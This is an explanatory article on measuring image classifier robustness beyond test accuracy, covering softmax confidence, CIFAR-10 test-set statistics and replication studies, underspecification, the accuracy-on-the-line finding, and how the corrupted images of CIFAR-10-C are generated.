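# Measuring image classifier robustness beyond test accuracy: corruption error on CIFAR-10-C and AUROC for outlier detection

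## What an image classifier's test accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers that are tuned during training on images people have labelled. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. This accuracy is a good estimate of how well the classifier will do on more images from the same source. It does not cover images that have become blurred or noisy, or images of something outside the list of classes. Researchers have developed separate measurements for both cases.

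### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifier takes in these numbers and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

probability of class j = exp(logit of class j) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

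*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here chicken. Because the exponential function preserves order, this is always the class with the largest logit. Accuracy depends only on whether that class is correct, not on the probability of 0.69.

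Three properties of the softmax can cause problems when that probability is used as a measure of confidence. First, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the example leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image that matches every class badly can get the same 0.69 as an image that matches one of them well. Second, the exponential grows fast, so raising the chicken logit from 2.2 to 4.2 lifts its probability from 0.69 to 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident wrong answers to this growth. Third, the probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

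Training adds to the effect. The usual penalty for a training image is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the true class. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the image shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The penalty keeps shrinking after the predicted class is correct, so further training can push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without correcting any more images.

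### The CIFAR-10 images

Much of the research on classifier robustness uses one small dataset, CIFAR-10. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it as a labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models (programs that produce images), and it only later became a standard test for classifiers.

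Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image. The 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images are each divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier that guesses at random therefore gets about 10% right. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, and "truck" includes only big trucks. Pickup trucks belong to neither class, although they look similar to both.

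Experiments on CIFAR-10's small images take little compute, so researchers often tested new network designs on it before scaling them up to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results.

### The held-out test set and clean error

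Accuracy on the training images does not show whether a classifier can label new ones, because a program could score 100% by storing all 50,000 images with their labels and looking each one up. Classifiers are therefore tested on a held-out set of images. The test error is the share of these images that a classifier labels wrongly, or one minus the accuracy. It is called the clean error when the images are unmodified. An early neural network on Krizhevsky's page had a clean error of 18%, or 11% with data augmentation, which means also training on altered copies of the images. By 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel were using a network, trained on mirrored and cropped copies, that had a clean error of 4.96%, or 496 mistakes in 10,000 images.

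Nobody cares about those particular 10,000 images, of course. The quantity of interest is the error the classifier would make over the whole source from which they came, and the test set is a sample for estimating it. Statisticians call such a source a distribution. One can picture it as an endless supply of labelled images in which each kind of image turns up with a certain probability. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions that together justify the step from sample to source:

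- the test images are independent of the classifier, so that, for instance, none of them served in its training;
- they are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that about 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even when the error is near 50%, where the estimate is least precise. At lower error rates the estimate is tighter. For a clean error of 4.96%, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 4.5% to 5.4%, so two classifiers that differ by a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 may be equally good. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many images.

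The second condition matters more. CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting it because its makers picked the test images of each class at random and put the rest in the training set. The two sets therefore have the same photographic styles, backgrounds and image quality. If most dogs in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may learn to rely partly on the grass, and this does not lower its test accuracy, because most dogs in the test images stand on grass too. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that test accuracy works as an estimate because every correlation in the training images also holds in the test images. The 4.96% is therefore an estimate only for images from the same source, and not for photographs of dogs on a beach taken with a different camera.

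*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that test images come from the training distribution. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

### A blurred dog and an apple

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is later given. Two kinds need separate treatment because the classifier should respond to them differently. For example, a classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog, but it should flag a sharp photograph of an apple as an outlier, because apple is not one of its classes.

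The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, in which the images look different but the classes stay the same. The distribution P(x) of images x differs between training and use, but P(y | x), the probability of each class y given the image, does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a test suite for such problems, notes that a blurry dog is still a dog. Covariate shift can change images much more than blur does. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons of them.

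The apple image is an example of semantic shift, a change in what the image shows. Since "apple" is not among the ten classes, every label the classifier can give is wrong. The best it can do is mark the image as one it should not classify. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier to which users upload selfies. It should reject them, but a plain softmax classifier will label each one as some dish.

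Definitions of semantic shift vary in strictness. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* applies the term wherever the distribution of labels, P(y), differs between training and test. Read literally, that would include a test set with the same ten classes but twice as many dogs, though no image in it needs to be rejected. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) requires that the training and test images have no class in common. The apple meets this stricter definition, which is the useful one here because only an image outside every class leaves the classifier without a correct answer.

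The two shifts can also occur together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes. A blurred apple, for example, has shifted along both, and the classifier should reject it just as it should reject a sharp apple.

Researchers call images like the apple "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but a blurred dog also comes from a different distribution than sharp ones do. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) found agreement in the literature that semantic shift, as with the apple, makes an image OOD. They found no consensus about covariate shift, as with the blurred dog: some test sets left such images out, and others counted them as OOD. Counting them as OOD rewards a method for rejecting the blurred dog, which a good classifier would label correctly. The word "outlier" avoids this confusion if it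 covers only images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, which includes the apple but not the blurred dog.

The usual measure of how well a classifier still identifies deteriorated images is the mean corruption error (mCE), an average of its errors on test images with added noise, blur and similar damage. For CIFAR-10, these images make up a companion dataset named CIFAR-10-C.

Test accuracy also doesn't show whether the classifier's output gives any sign that an image belongs to none of its classes. CIFAR-10 has no apple class, for example, so every CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 100% on apples, but classifiers can differ in how much confidence they assign to the wrong label. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that classifiers often "fail silently", with high confidence in a badly wrong answer, and give the example of a medical diagnosis program that never flags the difficult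 cases a doctor should see. The standard measurement is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the known classes gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen outlier. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

"Robustness" has more than one meaning in this literature, and the mean corruption error belongs to only one of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the definition behind it. They start from ordinary test accuracy. Write f(x) for the class that the classifier f assigns to image x, and y for the true class; accuracy is then the probability that f(x) = y for an image drawn from the training distribution. Now let c be a corruption, a function that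 takes an image and returns a damaged copy, and let C be a whole set of them. Then:

corruption robustness = average, over corruptions c in C, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

The images and their labels are the same as before, except that the images are now damaged. Under the definition, an answer is correct when it matches the label of the undamaged image. This is fair as long as the class remains recognisable. If the blur is so heavy that nobody could make out a dog, it is no longer reasonable to expect the answer "dog".

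The formal definition of corruption robustness averages accuracy over corruptions, weighting each by its approximate frequency in the world. If a classifier gets 90% of noisy images right, 80% of blurred ones and 40% of foggy ones, and the three are equally common, its corruption robustness is 70%. If 60% of the corrupted images are noisy, 35% blurred and only 5% foggy, the same classifier reaches 84%. Any single figure for corruption robustness therefore depends on a judgement about which corruptions to include and how much each should count.

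Adversarial robustness is a different property. An adversarial image is one to which somebody has added a small distortion, designed to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as follows, with δ for the distortion and b for a limit on its size:

adversarial robustness = minimum, over distortions δ smaller than b, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y

The formula now takes a minimum instead of an average. As written, the minimum is over a single distortion added to every image, although attackers in practice usually craft a new one for each image. The limit b is small, often too small for a person to notice the change, whereas snow or fog can alter most of an image's pixels by a large amount. An adversarial distortion has to suit the classifier under attack, so each new classifier requires a new search, and a failed search may only mean that the attacker did not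 look hard enough. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences. Corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so researchers can corrupt the test images once, publish them, and compare every later classifier on identical files.

Whether worst-case or average performance matters more depends on what one expects to go wrong. The worst case matters more for deliberate manipulation. For poor light, camera shake or a dirty lens, an average over common kinds of damage is more useful. Speech recognition researchers had long focused more on street noise and background chatter than on hostile audio, because such noise is always present. Performance on one kind of robustness also doesn't determine performance on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, an adversarial defence that attackers had already found a way around, and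 it still made a classifier's predictions considerably steadier under small everyday changes to the image.

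## Why a single held-out test set is not enough

### Chance and wrong labels

Part of every test score is luck, and the standard error measures how much. For a classifier with true accuracy p, it is the typical distance between p and the score on n test images:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 10,000, this comes to 0.22 percentage points.

Comparing two classifiers requires allowing for chance in both scores. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.31 points, and a gap of less than about 0.6 points could easily be chance. In practice, both classifiers are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the standard error. Suppose one makes 500 mistakes and the other 480, with 400 in common. The comparison then depends only on the remaining 100 and 80 mistakes, and the standard error of their difference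 is √180, or about 13 images. The lead of 20 images is about 1.5 standard errors, which is still too little to say with confidence which classifier is better.

Some of the test labels are also wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used datasets. They used a classifier's predictions to list images with doubtful labels, and five paid workers then checked each one. An image counted as mislabelled if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. For CIFAR-10, the workers checked 275 images and rejected the labels of 54, or 0.54% of the test set. A majority agreed on one other class for only 18 of the 54. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody checked the other 9,725 images. On ImageNet the same procedure gave 6%, and experts who also examined a sample of the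 unlisted images put the figure closer to 20%.

Having half a per cent of test labels wrong hardly matters for a classifier with a clean error of 18%. But a classifier with a clean error of 1.6% makes only 160 mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test set, and up to a third of them could be on images with wrong labels.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of classifiers on the full test set unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking nearly reversed. Among 34 ImageNet classifiers, the large network NASNet ranked first on these images against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks may have learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, which would raise their test accuracy without making them better at recognising objects. The same pattern appeared among 13 CIFAR-10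 classifiers, but this is weak evidence because that ranking was based on only 18 images.

### Thousands of papers, one test set

The standard error above applies only if the designers chose the classifier without looking at its test score. Few CIFAR-10 classifiers meet that condition, because researchers often use the test set to adjust training settings, and new designs start from older ones that scored well on the same test set.

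Choosing the classifier with the highest test score inflates that score. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true accuracy of exactly 95%, and their chance variations in test score are independent. The best of them will score about 95.5% on average, then fall back to 95% on fresh images. With 15,000 such classifiers, roughly one for each CIFAR-10 paper, the top score would be about 95.9%. The effect is smaller for real classifiers because they share many mistakes. Repeated tuning can increase the inflation, because designers keep whatever happened to suit the test images.

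One can test for this kind of overfitting by collecting new images in the same way as the old ones. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) did this for CIFAR-10, whose images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset sorted by search keyword. The researchers traced the CIFAR-10 images to their keywords and matched the keyword proportions in their new set. One researcher picked candidate images by following the original student labellers' instructions, and another reviewed the choices. They removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new set until it was complete. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

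In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They gathered photographs from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and asked at least ten paid workers per image whether it showed a given class. The share of workers who said yes is the image's selection frequency. They then chose images so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original ImageNet images.

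Recht and colleagues found that every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. The table gives some of their results.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
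| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The rankings hardly changed. On CIFAR-10.1 a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

On ImageNetV2, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original test set corresponds to 1.11 points on the new one. Rankings were less stable among classifiers with nearly equal original scores. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment, the top five scored between 96.9% and 97.1% on the original test set. On the new one they scored between 91.4% and 93.0%, and the fifth moved up to second. Some of this change is due to chance, since a score on 2,000 images is uncertain by more than a percentage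 point in either direction.

### What caused the drops

Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the sources they come from. If L stands for a classifier's error, the change splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Recht and colleagues use the term adaptivity gap for L(S) − L(D), the amount by which tuning on S makes a classifier look better than it is. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), arises if the new source is harder than the old one. The remaining term, L(D′) − L(S′), is random sampling error in the new test set, and it is far too small to explain a drop of 8 points.

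The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new images in CIFAR-10.1. Each percentage point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.69 points on CIFAR-10.1. Adaptivity should have produced the opposite pattern, because later classifiers are the product of more tuning on the original test images.

In the CIFAR-10 study, Recht and colleagues also reshuffled the original dataset. They moved the old test images into the training set, held out a fifth of the old training images instead, and retrained three classifiers. If years of tuning had fitted the designs to those particular 10,000 test images, accuracy should have fallen, but it stayed about the same. Their best classifier scored 97.2% to 97.4%, compared with 97.1% on the original test set.

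Other explanations accounted for little of the drop. About 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images, which made the old test set slightly too easy, but this explains at most one percentage point of the drop. Tuning one network's training settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

The group concluded that the distribution gap was the most likely cause of the accuracy drop, with the new images slightly harder despite their care. Their ImageNet work showed how easily this can happen. When they took only the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, but on ImageNetV2 it was 11.8 points lower. Both sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the group had checked both for wrong labels. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every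 classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, because this would not change the ranking or the slope. The reshuffling is some evidence against that too, at least for the three classifiers involved.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. Selection frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers had rated each image. Most Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet images, which had already been filtered, so a candidate with a high selection frequency was more likely to owe it to luck than an ImageNet image with the same frequency. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the two sets should have matched. After correcting for this bias, they estimated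 that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, which was built without selection frequencies. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain there, because the new images do not seem to be harder for people. In a preliminary experiment by Recht and colleagues, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the classifiers as on the corresponding original images.

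### Equal accuracy, unequal behaviour

A new test set made by the same procedure as the original is a very mild distribution shift. Under stronger shifts, classifiers with the same test accuracy can perform differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute these differences to the training procedure, which they call underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers with about the same held-out accuracy.

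Neural networks start from random numbers, so training the same network twice on the same images yields two different classifiers. One might recognise dogs mainly by their shape and the other partly by the grass they stand on. The two will score alike on test images where both cues work. Nothing in the training procedure favours the classifier that relies on shape, so chance determines which one a researcher gets. In the more familiar problem, where the training images themselves favour the wrong cue, one would expect every run to fail in the same way.

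D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes all the random choices in training. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then tested the 50 classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet images similar to CIFAR-10-C, at the strongest of its five levels. On pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so one run might get 17% right and another 22%. With 50,000 images, sampling error accounts for only about 0.2 points of that deviation. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for reduced contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for changed brightness. They found no reliable correlation between a run's accuracy on the clean images and its accuracy on any of the corrupted ones.

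A larger network trained on far more data had the same problem. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, but on reduced-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

The same thing happened when the group trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The classifiers differed only in the random start of the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers) on the four familiar camera types, so the standard test results could not have revealed that their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

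### Accuracy on the line

There is, however, a great deal of evidence that test accuracy is a useful guide to accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained classifiers, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on images from the training source. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line.

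The line is straightest on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point that has that share of a standard bell curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 84% to 97.7% is then as large as the step from 50% to 84%, which accounts for gains being harder to make near 100%.

On CIFAR-10.1, the best classifier in the table above lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy and the worst lost 12.5, which makes the best one look much more robust. On the probit scale, however, both lost about 0.45. Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model that produces this pattern. Each classifier has a skill level, each image has a difficulty level, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If the new images are harder on average by a fixed amount, every classifier's accuracy falls equally on the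 probit scale.

The next table shows how well the line fits for several shifts. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10 (ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years (worst-performing region) | 0.984 |
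| CIFAR-10 with added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Classifiers stayed on the line relating test accuracy to accuracy under shift when they were trained on more images, for longer or with different settings. In most cases, then, whatever raised test accuracy also raised accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues conclude that a method for making classifiers more robust should put them above the line, where they are more accurate on shifted images than their test accuracy predicts. Higher accuracy on shifted images is not enough, because any improvement in test accuracy would bring some of that increase.

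Accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data least well in Camelyon17, a medical dataset where the task is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training images. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one.

Within CIFAR-10-C, fog and brightness follow the line, while Gaussian noise is among the corruptions that follow it least. Miller and colleagues drew a possible explanation from a theoretical model. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so images vary a great deal in their broad patterns and little in their fine detail. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, which obscures the fine detail first. It therefore harms a classifier that relies on fine detail much more than one that relies on broad shapes, even if both have the same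 test accuracy. To test this explanation, they made noise with the same correlations between pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The straight lines are consistent with the results for the 50 ResNets. Miller and colleagues compared classifiers of widely different accuracy, and over such a range a line can fit almost perfectly even if individual classifiers miss it by a percentage point. For shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, they conjecture only that the line holds to within one percentage point. The 50 ResNets had practically the same test accuracy, so any differences between them on shifted images were departures from the line. A classifier with 95% test accuracy will very probably do better in fog than one with 85%, but if both have 95%, one has to test them on foggy images to find out which does better.

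### Predicting failure from the original images

It would be useful to predict such failures from the original images alone, using a measure other than accuracy. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, using a network's features, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before the logits. The features of each class, such as dogs, form a cloud of points, with one point per image.

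One group trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many settings, all reaching a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer to recognise the classes of another dataset, such as CIFAR-100, and measured accuracy on that dataset. This accuracy shows whether the features are useful for new classes, but not whether the original classifier would flag images of those classes as outliers.

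Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a weak and inconsistent predictor of how well networks did on new classes. Two properties of the clouds predicted this better. The first is their effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud spreads, with more weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The second, which Chou and colleagues call utility, is low when training has squeezed the clouds together more than is needed to separate the classes. Networks with low values of both did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on too few features, and that those features are useful mainly for the original classes.

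They then applied the two measures to ImageNet networks that the software library PyTorch offers in both an older and a newer trained version. In the 126 comparisons where the measures gave a clear result, choosing by them identified the version that did better on new classes 92 times (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but that figure may not hold for other networks. The newer version always had the higher accuracy, so the 37% mainly reflects how well PyTorch's newer training methods suit new classes.

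On CIFAR-10-C, however, where the classes stay the same, test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images, although it did not work in every case. The link between squeezed clouds and failure disappeared.

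## How the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C are made

Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C by applying 19 types of corruption, such as fog, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. An algorithm generates each type at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The corrupted images keep their original labels, and the dataset has no training images.

### Corruption types and files

Fifteen of the 19 types are the main ones, on which researchers report results. They fall into four groups:

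- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The other four types are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, one for each group. They are for validation, which means checking and adjusting a method before the final test.

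Five severities of 10,000 images make 50,000 images per type. The 15 main types therefore have 750,000 images, and all 19 have 950,000.

Each corruption type has its own file. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich's download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the first 10,000 images in a file have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5. The test image at position 1,234 appears again at positions 11,234, 21,234, 31,234 and 41,234. All 19 image files share one label file. The download is 2.9 GB, the size of 950,000 uncompressed images with 3,072 one-byte numbers each. The ImageNet version, ImageNet-C, consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so even its noisy images have slight JPEG damage.

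### Five corruptions, step by step

The formulas below use pixel values between 0 and 1. "Clip" means to set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Each value is then converted back to a whole number from 0 to 255.

A parameter c sets the strength, and its values for CIFAR-10 differ from those for ImageNet. The software library yamle includes an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, with these values for images of 32 by 32 pixels:

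| Corruption | What the parameter sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the noise | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | average light count at full intensity | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Defocus blur (disc) | radius of the disc, in pixels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defocus blur (smoothing) | spread of the smoothing, in pixels | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
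| Contrast | share of the contrast that remains | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Gaussian noise, which real cameras produce in poor light, adds a random number n to each value x:

new value = clip(x + n), with n from a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation c

The code draws a separate n for each of the 3,072 values, so the image fills with coloured specks. At severity 5, about a third of the values change by more than 0.10, or 25 steps on the 0–255 scale.

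Shot noise imitates the way a camera sensor counts particles of light. The count k is random and has an average of c × x:

new value = clip(k ÷ c), with k from a Poisson distribution of mean c × x

The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent random events, and its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Before clipping, the noise in the new value therefore has a standard deviation of √(x ÷ c). A smaller c means fewer counts and stronger noise. Brighter pixels get more noise, and black pixels stay black. For a mid-grey value of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 0.03 at severity 1 to 0.10 at severity 5, close to the figures for Gaussian noise.

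Defocus blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours:

new value = clip(sum of weight × value over the pixel and its neighbours)

The code calculates the weights by placing a disc of the given radius on the pixel grid, weighting every pixel inside it equally, and then smoothing these weights slightly. At severities 1 to 3 the radius is less than one pixel, so the disc covers only the central pixel and all the blur comes from the smoothing. The central pixel keeps 85%, 62% and 45% of the weight, respectively. At severity 4 the disc also covers the four direct neighbours, and each of the five pixels gets 20%. At severity 5 it covers three by three pixels, and each gets 11%.

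The contrast corruption moves each value towards m, the average of that colour over the whole image:

new value = clip(m + c × (x − m))

Brightness uses a different description of colour, in terms of hue, saturation and value. "Value" here means the largest of the three numbers for red, green and blue. The code adds c to it, clips the result at 1 and converts the pixel back:

new V = clip(V + c), with V the largest of the three colour values

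Hue and saturation do not change, so red, green and blue all grow by the same factor, new V ÷ V.

Take a brown pixel with red 0.60, green 0.40 and blue 0.20, in an image whose average is 0.50 for every colour. For the noise, suppose that the three random draws happen to be +1, −0.5 and +2 standard deviations. The results, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Corruption | Severity 1 (red, green, blue) | Severity 5 (red, green, blue) |
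|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.64, 0.38, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.35, 0.40 |
| Contrast | 0.58, 0.43, 0.28 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.46 |
| Brightness | 0.65, 0.43, 0.22 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 |

At severity 5, noise has raised the pixel's blue value above its green value, although green was twice blue in the original. Reduced contrast has turned the pixel almost grey. Increased brightness has multiplied its red, green and blue values by 1.5.

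With shot noise, the red value of 0.60 has an average count of 300 at severity 1 (0.60 × 500), with a standard deviation of 17. At severity 5, the average count is 30 (0.60 × 50), with a standard deviation of 5.5. A count of 36 would change the red value from 0.60 to 0.72.

Contrast and brightness changes are easier to undo than noise because they apply one rule to the whole image. Stretching the values back would largely restore a low-contrast image, although at severity 5 the original 255 steps shrink to about 38 and rounding erases the finer differences. Noise gives each value its own random change, so no such rule can remove it.

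### The other types

The other ten main types work as follows, again with the CIFAR-10 values from yamle:

| Type | What the code does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | sets random values to 0 or 1 | 1% of values | 7% of values |
| Glass blur | swaps nearby pixels at random and blurs slightly | one round | two rounds, more blur |
| Motion blur | averages pixels along a line at a random angle | spread of 1 pixel | spread of 2.5 pixels |
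| Zoom blur | averages the image with enlarged copies of itself | up to about 5% larger | up to about 25% larger |
| Snow | adds random white streaks and makes the image paler | 5% of a paler copy | 20% of a paler copy |
| Frost | adds part of a photograph of frost | all of the image + 20% frost | 75% of the image + 45% frost |
| Fog | adds a random cloud pattern and rescales the result | cloud weight 0.2 | cloud weight 1.5 |
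| Elastic distortion | stretches the image, as a whole or in small regions | whole image only | mainly small regions |
| Pixelation | shrinks the image and enlarges it again | shrinks to 30 pixels wide | shrinks to 20 pixels wide |
| JPEG compression | saves the image as a compressed JPEG | quality 80 | quality 40 |

The four validation types are similar in construction:

| Type | What the code does | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
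|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | adds noise in proportion to each value | 6% of the value | 20% of the value |
| Gaussian blur | averages neighbours, with less weight for farther ones | spread of 0.4 pixels | spread of 1 pixel |
| Spatter | covers parts of the image with drops | water | mud |
| Saturation | makes colours weaker or stronger | 0.3 times as strong | 2.5 times, plus 0.2 |

For some corruption types, raising the severity changes the kind of damage as well as the amount. Saturation weakens the colours at severities 1 and 2 but strengthens them at 3 to 5. Spatter changes from water to mud at severity 4.

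Many corruption types also vary randomly within each severity level. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich included this variation because real corruptions also differ at the same intensity.

### Rules for training and testing

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare this with how easily people recognise objects through a new Instagram filter. If a classifier was trained on fog generated by the same algorithm, its score on fog will overstate its robustness to new corruptions.

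*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. The 2019 version only discourages such training, but it requires researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Other distortions, such as uniform noise, are allowed, as are mirroring and cropping. Deciding how closely such augmentations may resemble the test corruptions is a separate problem.

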